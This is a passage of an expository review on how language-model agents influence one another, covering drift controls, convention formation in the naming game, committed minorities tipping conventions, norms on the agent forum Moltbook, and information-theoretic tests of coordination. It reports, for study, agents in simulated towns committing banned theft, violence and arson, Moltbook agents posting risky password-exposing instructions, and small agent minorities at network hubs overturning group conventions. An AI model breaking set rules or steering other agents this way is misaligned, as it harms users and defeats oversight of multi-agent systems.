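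Without this control, one would attribute the whole 0.917 to social contact. A language model's next answer depends on the text in its context, and 30 rounds of budget discussion add a lot of text whether or not someone else wrote half of it. The paper's title and conclusion still attribute the drift to social interaction, which is more than the comparison supports. The same problem affects field studies, because an agent that changes after a month on Moltbook has also spent that month reading its own posts.

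Even the direction of the drift may come from the topic more than from the partners. Agents that talked about Greenfield shifted towards extraversion and neuroticism in all eight runs, relative to agents given only the brief. In the Riverton runs, they shifted away from agreeableness in all eight and from openness in seven. If agents mainly picked up each other's quirks, groups discussing the same topic would probably move in different directions.

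Word overlap gives better evidence that partners influenced each other. Every five rounds, the researchers asked each agent what it believed about the budget, then compared word overlap within groups of four with overlap between groups. Overlap between groups is a good baseline for chance because the model, instructions and topic are the same. Among agents that talked without any brief, the gap between within-group and between-group overlap grew from 0.027 to 0.109 in Greenfield and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. Among agents that wrote alone, it went from 0.026 to 0.024 in Greenfield and from 0.020 to 0.004 in Riverton. The groups that talked started out identical but developed their own vocabularies, which only contact within the group can readily explain. The researchers ran no test after a delay, so it is unknown whether the agents would have kept these vocabularies.

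The size of the effect also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, conversation added 1.645 and 1.289 to the drift of agents with only a brief. With GPT-4.1-mini, it added 0.112 and 0.003, neither significant. GLM-4.7-Flash gave almost random answers to the questionnaire, so its results can't show whether contact had an effect. Only the original model had the control in which agents wrote alone, so we don't know how much of the other models' drift required a partner.

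### A group is one observation

Zheng and colleagues compared runs instead of individual agents because the agents in a group share a history. If one agent makes a striking argument in the second round, all of its partners may repeat it, and counting each repetition as separate evidence overstates the result. Whether a study counts agents or runs can change its conclusion. In Riverton, the difference between agents with both a brief and a conversation and agents with neither had p = 0.002 when each agent counted separately, but p = 0.055 when each run counted once.

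The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of agents in a group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike agents in the same group are than agents in different groups. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 100 agents in a group and an ICC of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the group is worth about nine independent agents.

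In SocCogEval, the correlations were small, at −0.079 and 0.034 for groups that had talked and 0.129 and 0.043 for groups that had only read briefs. The largest, which reduces the effective number of agents from 40 to 21, came from agents that had never been in contact. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs, but they don't support the claim in the paper's title that interaction broke the agents' independence. Conversation raised the average drift, but an average can rise while agents remain independent, as it did for those that wrote alone. Counting runs rather than agents is still safer, because nobody can know in advance that the correlation will be small.

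By this standard, Moltbook is a single observation, despite its millions of posts. Researchers can measure precisely what happened there, but they can't tell from it alone whether a second forum with the same agents and rules would develop the same way. Comparing Moltbook with Chirper.ai gives two observations, which differ in model, memory, period and design.

### Predicting agents with and without their neighbours

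Another way to test for dependence between agents is to predict each agent's behaviour without using the others, then check whether including them improves the prediction. In *Physics of Agents* (August 2026), El, Paeng and colleagues did this with about 10,000 simulated communities, mostly of 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and took one of two positions on a maths problem or a political statement. Over eight rounds, it exchanged messages with neighbours that the researchers had labelled friendly or unfriendly. The researchers also generated the network, so agents couldn't choose like-minded neighbours.

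They borrowed their model from the physics of magnets. In its simplest form, the probability that agent i takes the position +1 in the next round is

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, sⱼ is a neighbour's present position (+1 or −1), and Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. The term gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The full model has separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly ties. The interaction-free baseline drops the sum and keeps only gᵢ. A third version, called mean-field, replaces the neighbours with the average opinion of the whole community.

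El and colleagues scored the predictions so that changes of opinion counted as much as the more common cases in which an agent keeps its position. Always predicting no change therefore scores 50%. The table gives scores for predicting the next round on new questions, on networks of the same kind as those used to fit the models.

| Model and type of question | Interaction-free | Mean-field | Full model |
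|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 50.9% | 57.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 49.9% | 65.4% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, political | 60.8% | 68.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, maths | 59.0% | 72.6% | 80.5% |

The interaction-free baseline was also close to chance for the other two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's agents were more predictable from persona and question alone, so less of their behaviour is left for contact to explain.

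The gap between the mean-field and full models is better evidence of influence than the gap between the interaction-free and full models. If a question pushes all the agents towards one answer, their shared opinion reflects that push, so neighbours' opinions can help predict an agent's answer without influencing it. The mean-field model already captures this common leaning. The identity of the neighbours and the sign of the ties add another 28 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, but only seven for Gemma.

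The experiment measures immediate dependence but not lasting influence, because each agent's inbox held only the latest messages. Agents also saw labels indicating which neighbours to regard as friendly, which may have made them easier to sway than agents on an open forum. Predictions were less accurate when the model had to forecast all eight rounds from the opening opinions alone. For GPT-4o-mini on maths problems, the full model's score fell from 86.2% to 68.2%, compared with 55.6% for assuming that no agent ever changes position.

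*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* ran a field version of this test on Chirper.ai. It predicted whether agents leaned liberal or conservative, first from their backstories alone and then with information about their neighbours added, which raised the F1 score from 64.2 to 69.2. But the agents had chosen their own neighbours, so a tendency to choose similar ones (homophily) could by itself explain the improvement.

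## Shared conventions and norms

An agent may also respond to the group as a whole by following a rule because it expects other agents to follow it. In controlled experiments, language-model agents have settled on such rules by themselves. The evidence from Moltbook is much weaker, partly because agents that run on similar models share many habits before they interact.

### Conventions, norms and habits

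The philosopher David Lewis described a convention as the solution to a coordination problem. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same, so each driver chooses the side they expect others to choose. Punishment is hardly necessary, because a driver who breaks the convention is likely to crash.

Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms adds a second expectation. People follow a norm partly because they believe that others think they ought to, and may disapprove if they don't. For example, knowing that everyone else queues isn't enough reason to join the end, because a person gains by jumping the queue, but the prospect of an angry reaction may be enough. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines norms by mutual expectations and the possible threat of punishment.

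Agents can share a habit without expecting anything of each other. If every copy of a model ends its posts with a question, the agents behave alike, but each would do the same on its own. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses the term "emulated regularity" for a pattern that a model picked up in training. People once maintained the pattern by rewarding and punishing each other, but the agents that display it have never done so.

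Four tests help to distinguish conventions and norms from habits:

1. Restart the population several times under similar conditions. A habit will come out the same each time, but a convention may not, because it is arbitrary. Anagnou and Salge cite a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish undercutting. Over 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices.
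2. Replace the members one at a time. A convention should survive because newcomers learn it. The newcomers must not already have the pattern, so copies of the same model may prove nothing.
3. Change what an agent expects. If it sees that others have dropped the pattern and carries on regardless, its behaviour didn't depend on them.
4. Break the pattern and watch for a reaction. Criticism or exclusion suggests a norm. Anagnou and Salge propose the reverse experiment, which is to remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other and see whether the pattern disappears.

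Each test can mislead. People often follow a norm long after enforcement stops, so a pattern that survives the removal of punishment may still have begun as a norm. Agents may also apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again, so researchers should measure compliance by agents' actions rather than their promises.

Identical outcomes don't rule out interaction either. High-speed trading firms invest in faster connections only because their rivals do, yet the race always ends at the limit of current technology. The firms respond to each other, but the structure of the market allows only one outcome. Anagnou and Salge call this "social scaffolding".

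### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides the best evidence that agents can form a convention. It uses the naming game, which researchers had already studied with people and simple simulated agents. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

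Each agent sees a record of its own last five interactions, including its partners' choices, and an instruction to maximise its points. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population. Agents get no reward for group-wide agreement, and the program shuffles the list of letters each time so that they can't agree just by picking the first one.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the group agreed on a single letter, and with all but Llama 2 it did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

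The winning letter varied between runs, as expected of a convention, though some letters won more often than others. When the list was the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting with others. Whether the game produces a convention or little more than a shared habit can therefore depend on the list.

### Three rounds with two names

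The researchers also ran the game with only two names, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match it repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time.

The table shows three invented rounds with four agents, in which each agent after the first round makes its most likely choice.

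| Round | One pair | Other pair | Total scores of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plays Q, B plays M | C plays M, D plays M | −50, −50, 100, 100 |
| 2 | A plays M, C plays M | B plays Q, D plays M | 50, −100, 200, 50 |
| 3 | A plays M, B plays M | C plays M, D plays Q | 150, 0, 150, 0 |

After the mismatch in round 1, A and B each switch to the name the other used, while C and D keep M. By round 3, B has failed once with M and once with Q. An agent with that memory returns to M 84.8% of the time. D, whose last attempt with M failed, tries Q.

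If every Q and M in the table were swapped, B would have failed first with Q and then with M. An agent that treated the names alike would then return to Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama 3.1 does so only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, Llama 3.1 chooses M 56.3% of the time in its third interaction, although it had no preference in its first. More agents then succeed with M and repeat it, and the group tends to settle on M.

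Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that is absent in individual agents, or more precisely, in agents with an empty memory. The model tilts towards M in response to certain histories, and interaction supplies those histories. A single-question safety test with no history would miss this bias.

The same probabilities suggest that the convention could outlast its members, because a newcomer would learn it from a single interaction. A newcomer to a group that has settled on M would play M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction and about 97% in its second (0.508 × 0.990 + 0.492 × 0.951).

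### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-name game with four models and eleven pairs of words. To simulate large groups, they recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and had simulated agents choose according to those probabilities. The team includes all three researchers from the original experiment, so this isn't an independent replication.

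Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", for example, single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of a group's preference also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups favoured "her" on two of the models and "his" on the other two.

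In small groups, luck in the first few meetings can decide which word wins, but as groups grow, luck averages out and the same word wins in more of the runs. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

This is a problem for the test of restarting the population, because a large group will give the same answer every time, just as agents with a shared habit would, even though each agent is still reacting to its partners. Anagnou and Salge would then classify the result as social scaffolding rather than a norm. A better test of whether the agents interacted is to compare the group's choice with what the same agents choose alone, as Flint and colleagues did.

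Experiments on opinions also suggest that agents in larger groups still respond to each other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the majority's view affects an agent's choice in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

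Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They started with a group in complete agreement and added committed agents that always used the other name. With enough committed agents, the whole group switched, but with fewer, the others mostly kept the old name.

The number of committed agents needed to move a group to another name depended heavily on the model and on which name the group was using. It took fewer to move a group to the name it would probably have chosen anyway. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker name with no committed agents. Experiments with people have found a tipping point of about 25%, and theoretical models give 10–40%.

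The extremes aren't strictly comparable. The 2% was one agent in a group of 48 whose members remembered three interactions, while the 67% was 16 agents, a majority, in a group of 24 whose members remembered five.

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. On a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 2.6% when they occupied the hubs, 16.0% when placed at random, and 34.9% when they occupied the least connected positions.

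The network also sometimes changed the outcome. GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" in large groups where any two agents could meet, but always settled on "he" when each of 100,000 agents had only four fixed neighbours.

Moltbook also has hubs, but these percentages don't apply to it. Its agents don't earn points for matching, and a comment from a well-connected account may have no effect on the agents that read it. The ranking of positions is more likely to generalise than the percentages, since it held in every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested.

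### Did the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only have been reproducing their training data. They gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and stated that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the program narrows an agent's options to the last name that matched, which makes agreement almost automatic.

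The objection about narrowing seems minor. Llama 3.1 repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time when either name was possible, so it would behave much the same without such a rule.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that every model they questioned answered that it was playing against a single opponent. In a population, rigidly repeating the first name that worked would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would stick to different names. They also argue that a committed minority could not overturn an agreement if the agents were following a memorised script towards it.

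The dispute is more about whether the convention is spontaneous than about whether the agents interact. Even an agent that learned its strategy from a textbook has to look at its partner's last choice to apply it. The experiments can't show that agents would form conventions without an incentive. Anagnou and Salge note that the prompt rewards matching, and that such rewards were already known to produce conventions in much simpler agents.

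### Warnings and votes on Moltbook

Moltbook offers no such reward. The main case for norms there comes from a study by Manik and Wang, summarised by Zerhoudi and colleagues. About 18% of 39,026 posts urged other agents to act, but toxic responses were rare. Manik and Wang interpret replies that warn against risky instructions as a sign that agents regulate each other, much as people do on social networks.

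A simpler explanation is that companies train their models to give such warnings. If an agent posts a command that would expose passwords, a model with safety training may object whether or not its community has any rule about passwords. Anagnou and Salge accept that this training can itself be seen as a kind of norm enforcement, since people reward the answers they approve of. But that enforcement happened before the agents met, not within the group that now displays the pattern.

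Researchers could help separate the two explanations with a control run that shows the risky post to the same models outside Moltbook. If the warning rate were 30% both there and on the site, no social explanation would be needed. If the rate on the site were 45%, something about the site would be making warnings more common, though it might be an instruction file rather than a norm.

Better evidence that the warnings work as sanctions would be that agents who receive them go on to post fewer risky instructions than similar agents that nobody warned. The difference between a habit and a norm matters because a habit restrains only agents that have had the right training, while a norm could also restrain an agent without that training if it responds to the others' disapproval.

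Agents on Moltbook hardly ever use downvotes, the obvious way to show disapproval on a forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote, or about one in 6,200. Part of the reason is that agents rarely vote on comments at all. But about 2.7% of comments, roughly 181,000, had an upvote, so comments with a downvote were still less than 1% as common as those with an upvote. The researchers write that 10–20% of votes on Reddit are typically downvotes, though they give no source for this.

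The lack of downvotes is good evidence that voting doesn't enforce norms on Moltbook, but weaker evidence that there are no norms. Language models tend to be polite, and the agents' checklist didn't even include upvoting until March. Agents could also express disapproval in words or ignore whoever breaks a rule.

### Comparing communities instead of runs

Researchers can't restart Moltbook to see whether other rules would emerge, but they can compare its communities. Anagnou and Salge describe a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where labourers paid to use land with a share of the harvest. Neighbours in one village nearly always split the crop the same way, while another village with similar soil and rainfall might use a different split. The environment may explain why people share harvests, but it doesn't explain why a village uses a particular split.

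Moltbook's communities show no such pattern in what they discuss. In 92.5% of them, Zerhoudi and colleagues found every topic in roughly equal proportions, although the site's instructions advise agents to stay on topic. A travel community, for example, evidently has no working norm that posts should be about travel. It might still have its own style of greeting or argument, which a count of topics would not show.

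Li and colleagues looked for agreement across the whole site by averaging the embeddings of each day's posts. These averages soon became almost identical from one day to the next, but individual posts remained very different from each other. Averages over tens of thousands of posts will be nearly identical whenever the mix of topics stays the same, even if the agents never read each other, so the stable average isn't a sign of convergence.

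The agents' vocabulary also kept changing, with new words and phrases appearing and old ones dropping out, which is evidence against a growing common language. Some of this turnover is an artifact of the measure, though. It counts a phrase as gone after its last appearance in the data, even if the phrase was only temporarily out of use when collection stopped.

Agents didn't agree on who or what was important on the site, either. The few that answered Li and colleagues' requests for recommendations often referred to accounts or posts that didn't exist. Without shared references, agents would have more trouble building reputations, which people often rely on to enforce norms. But a norm doesn't strictly require such references, since people can agree to queue without agreeing on who is famous.

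### One example or several

If a norm did start to spread, researchers would want to know how many examples an agent has to see before adopting it. This matters for harmful practices such as cheating, which might spread from a single example.

In simple contagion, one contact can be enough, and each further contact adds an independent chance. If each contact has a 10% chance of success, the probability of adoption after k contacts is

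P = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

which is 10% after one contact, 19% after two and 27% after three. In complex contagion, an agent needs reinforcement from several others. It might adopt the practice 1% of the time after one contact, 3% after two and 40% after three. The number of contacts at which adoption jumps is the agent's adoption threshold.

An adoption curve should distinguish simple from complex contagion. It plots the share of agents that have adopted a practice against the number of adopters they have met. Network structure can also help distinguish them. Ties between distant groups speed up simple contagion more than complex contagion, because a single distant contact can't provide the reinforcement that complex contagion needs.

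Lorenzetti and colleagues give three reasons why it is difficult to tell which kind of contagion spreads a norm. The effect of repeated contact is hard to separate from homophily and from pressure to conform. The gains and losses from following a norm vary, which changes the threshold for adopting it. The shape of a network can also speed up or slow down adoption in ways that look like either kind of contagion.

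Homophily alone can look like reinforcement. Suppose receptive agents adopt a practice 50% of the time and unreceptive ones 5% of the time, however many contacts they have. If 20% of the agents with one contact are receptive, 14% of them adopt. If 80% of the agents with three contacts are receptive, because similar agents cluster together, 41% adopt. If each contact gave an independent 14% chance of adoption, only 36% would adopt after three contacts. The 41% rate would therefore look like complex contagion, even though repeated contact had no effect.

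Differences in agents' thresholds can hide real reinforcement. If a third of the agents need one contact to adopt, a third need two and a third need three, adoption rises steadily from 33% to 67% to 100% with each contact. The curve has no jump, although two thirds of the agents needed more than one contact.

A simulation of human norms by Lorenzetti and colleagues shows that the overall pattern of spread reveals little about individual rules, because the same rules produced patterns typical of both simple and complex contagion. Each simulated person either copied a neighbour or chose the norm that would benefit them more among their neighbours, and nobody had a fixed threshold. When the new norm was much more convenient than the old one, extra long-distance ties sped up its spread, as in simple contagion. When it was only slightly more convenient, extra ties helped up to a point and then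 slowed it down, as in complex contagion.

With AI agents, an experimenter can randomize how many examples each one sees. It would also be worth varying the number of authors separately, by showing some agents three posts from one author and others one post from each of three authors. An agent that wakes on a timer may read a dozen posts at once, and it isn't obvious whether it treats them as independent opinions.

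### When a few accounts look like a group

Counting authors also matters when researchers infer a group's position from its posts. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts on Moltbook that speak for AI agents as a class. A post counted as a strong identity claim if it identified its author with AI agents and did at least two of the following: described shared circumstances, contrasted agents with outsiders such as humans or AI companies, or stated what agents are owed or what threatens them.

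On Moltbook, 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation made a strong claim of common identity, compared with 3.0% of posts that weren't about an outside event. If every post were independent, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). The difference could mean that agents respond to legal threats by asserting a common identity.

However, only 26 of the 227 authors in the analysis made any strong claim. Two of them wrote 44% of the claims, and five wrote 62%. One author wrote 13 of the 28 claims about legal events (46%). Without those 13 posts, the rate falls from 11.9% to 6.7%. In an analysis that allowed for differences between authors and posts, the effect of legal events was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

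Cha and Kim compare the most prolific authors to the activists who frame events for a human movement, but acknowledge that a few accounts with unusual prompts would produce the same data. There is no sign that other agents took up the cause. Strong claims drew no more comments than other posts about the same kind of event.

The classification is uncertain. Language models did the coding, and when a second model checked 50 posts that the first had marked as strong claims, it agreed on only 19. The exact shares could therefore change under a stricter reading.

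One safeguard is to require a minimum number of agents before calling a practice shared. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) simulated a town where ten agents lived for 15 days with more than 120 tools, such as sending messages or voting. They counted a tool as shared only if at least three agents had used it, so one agent's repeated use of a tool could not count as a group practice. Across five versions of the town, four with a single model and one with a mixture, the share of standard tools that met this threshold ranged from 21.4% to 82.1%.

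A threshold of three agents doesn't rule out a common cause. If each of ten agents has a 30% chance of trying a tool on its own, at least three will do so 62% of the time. About 30 of the standard tools were available to every agent from the start, so widespread use of them is no evidence that agents learned from each other.

Tools that the agents made themselves are a better test, because an agent can't already have a habit of using a tool that another agent has just invented. Across the five worlds, agents added only two such tools. They used one six times and the other three times, and each tool had fewer than three users.

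In the world where all ten agents ran on Claude, they added 32 articles to their constitution, but Akkil and colleagues caution that the number of articles doesn't show whether anyone obeyed them. Written rules also had very different effects in different populations. All five worlds began with the same bans on theft, violence and arson, yet the Claude agents committed none of these crimes, while the Gemini agents committed them throughout the 15 days.

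A comparison between worlds hints that agents adapt to the agents around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived with agents running on other models. The Grok agents ran on the same model in both worlds, so a fixed habit can't explain the difference. The other agents may have restrained them, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, the figures come from one run of each world, and the all-Grok population died out within four days. Several more runs of each world, compared over the same number of days, would show whether the drop is real.

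## Whether a group carries information its members do not

If every agent in a group follows the same rule, observing one agent is enough to tell what the whole group is doing. In other groups, only the members' combined behaviour predicts what happens next. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used information theory to look for such groups among agents that played a guessing game without exchanging messages. The experiment shows that instructions can change how the members' behaviour combines. It is less clear how much of the measured "synergy" reflects agents adjusting to one another.

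### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a group's result is as uncertain as a coin toss, and one agent's behaviour predicts it correctly 90% of the time. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, describe it as the strength of the evidence for a model in which two parts are coupled, which doesn't require that one part sends anything to the other.

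The information two sources give about an outcome can be redundant, synergistic or unique. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters. If both contain the same message, the information is redundant, because either letter is enough. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, because neither letter reveals the message without the other. Information that only one letter contains, and that can be read without the other, is unique to that letter.

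Partial information decomposition divides mutual information into these kinds. For two sources,

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or rule, in which the outcome is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Both bits are random, so each row of the table has probability one quarter.

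| First bit | Second bit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only that the first bit is 0 leaves two equally likely outcomes, and the same is true of every other value of either bit. Each bit alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, while both together give 1 bit. If none of the four quantities can be negative, the equations have only one solution, in which synergy is 1 bit and the other three are 0.

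The two bits could come from coins tossed in different cities and still be synergistic, because the synergy comes from the rule that combines them. Synergy about an outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that the sources affected each other.

### A guessing game without messages

In Riedl's game, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

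Identical agents can get stuck when their guesses must add up to a target. Riedl's 2026 project page gives the example of ten agents with a target of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. The group can succeed if five agents guess 5 and five guess 6, but no one can tell them which agents should guess which number. Groups of people often solve the game by settling into different roles.

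The main experiment used GPT-4.1 and 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, agents had only the instructions for the game, which recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- In the persona condition, each agent also had a short character description, such as a quantum computing engineer who is fond of classical music.
- In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might guess.

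The third prompt also included an instruction to consider what roles others might be playing and to "complement the group", so any complementary roles in that condition were partly requested. No group had this instruction without personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction alone from the effect of combining it with personas.

### Scores for pairs, whole groups and triplets

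Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. For a target of 55, the share was 5.5, so a guess of 7 became +1.5. Riedl then sorted these values into two categories, low and high, and calculated three scores.

The pairwise score is based on the information two agents' present states give about their joint state in the next round. Riedl decomposed that information and kept the synergistic part, which is available only from the two states together. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median over all of them.

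The second score compares the whole group with its parts:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, the total minus the target, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's state. The first term measures how well the present error predicts the next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's state, taken alone, predicts the next error.

Suppose two agents' choices alternate between matching and differing from one round to the next, although each agent's own choices look random. If V records whether they match, its current value predicts its next value exactly, while neither agent's choice predicts it at all, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose ten agents switch between high and low guesses together, and V is the group's error. V again predicts its next value exactly, but so does each agent's guess, so S = 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Because a tightly coupled group can score this low,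 Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, treat a negative score as inconclusive.

The triplet test measures I₃, the information that three agents' present states together give about the group's next error, and G₃, which is I₃ minus the information from the most informative pair among them. If that pair gives 0.30 bits and all three agents give 0.35, G₃ is 0.05 bits. The group's I₃ and G₃ are the medians over its 120 possible triplets.

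### Shuffling identities and shuffling time

Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. The identity shuffle reassigns the guesses within each round to different agents. Each round keeps its total, so changes shared by the whole group remain, but an agent that always guessed low no longer does so consistently. A score above this baseline shows that the agents are not interchangeable, but not that they adapted to each other, because an agent with a cautious persona might guess low in any group.

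The paper describes the time shuffle in two ways. In the main text, it shifts agents' sequences of guesses relative to each other. If A alternates between high and low while B alternates between low and high, their guesses balance. Shifting B's sequence by one round makes both guess high in the same rounds, although each still alternates. A score above this baseline rules out the agents' separate rhythms as the explanation. Common feedback could still explain the score, since "too high" is a signal for all ten agents to lower their guesses.

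The appendix instead describes reordering short blocks of rounds in the same way for every agent. This reordering keeps guesses from the same round together but destroys much of the order of rounds, including each agent's own pattern over time. This version rules out only that the order doesn't matter.

### What the instructions changed

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. Except in the first row, the p-values are from tests of whether scores tended to exceed the shuffled baseline after steady time trends were removed.

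| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy | Significant | Significant | p = 0.099 |
| Whole minus parts | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Triplet information, I₃ | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gain over the best pair, G₃ | Slightly positive, p = 0.026 | About 0 | About 0 |

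In the condition where agents thought about others, there was more information about the group's next error but less evidence of synergy. The project page describes both synergy measures as elevated in this condition, but the paper's figures don't support that. G₃ was about zero, meaning a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents aligned with the common feedback and did not form more complex combinations. The paper's "total stability" score isn't separate evidence, because it is I₃ divided by the uncertainty of the group's error, which is about 1 bit.

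Agents also differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and more still when they had the extra instruction. Riedl used statistical models to test whether some agents guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at a different rate. The same pattern appeared with three of the four other language models tried. The share of groups with significant differences rose from 68% to 77% to 86% with Llama 3.1 70B, from 64% to 77% to 86% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 89% to 94% to 97% with Qwen3. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 86% to 92%, then fell to 80%.

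The whole-minus-parts results are evidence about groups on average and can't show that a particular group is coordinated. Only about 3.5% of groups beat their shuffled versions at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining the p-values from all groups still gave p < 10⁻¹⁶, which can happen if many groups score slightly above their baselines. With time trends removed, the median group scored 0.073 bits above its baseline, and the middle half of groups ranged from −0.041 to 0.168 bits.

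A group with a negative uncorrected score can still beat the baseline if the baseline is even lower, but the theory guarantees synergy only when the uncorrected score is positive. The largest corrected score was 4.88 bits, although the first term of the formula can't exceed 1 bit when the error has only two categories. The shuffled versions of that group must therefore have scored about −3.9 bits or lower.

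### Success needed both kinds of information

Success rates for GPT-4.1 were similar in all three conditions. Across all the data, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The odds ratio for synergy was 27% larger with each additional unit of redundancy (e^0.24 = 1.27). A group may need both because, to reach a target of 55, for example, its members have to agree roughly on the right range, but some must choose 5 and others 6.

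Riedl calculated these scores from the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail keep playing and have more time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look harmful. About 23% of groups finished before round ten and had no score, so Riedl gave extra weight to similar groups that had scores. Riedl couldn't assign synergy or redundancy at random, so another feature of the groups may explain both their scores and their success.

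A further analysis estimated that thinking about others raised success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 7 (p = 0.053). This is hard to reconcile with the full-length games, in which that condition had the weakest evidence of synergy. The effect might be limited to early rounds.

With 100 groups per condition, three of the four other models had lower success with the extra instruction than with personas alone. Success fell from 75% to 71% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 71% to 58% with Qwen3, and from 14% to 5.5% with Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 59% to 61% with Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about why their guesses had produced contradictory feedback, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

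### Coordination without conversation

The ten agents in this game do not reply to each other, so there are no reply links, threads or reused wording to measure. Yet agents with the extra instruction differed consistently, and their behaviour predicted the group's next error, so agents can coordinate without conversation. Two bots can also thank each other a hundred times without adjusting anything else they do. A study of messages alone can therefore miss coordinated agents and count uncoordinated ones as coordinated.

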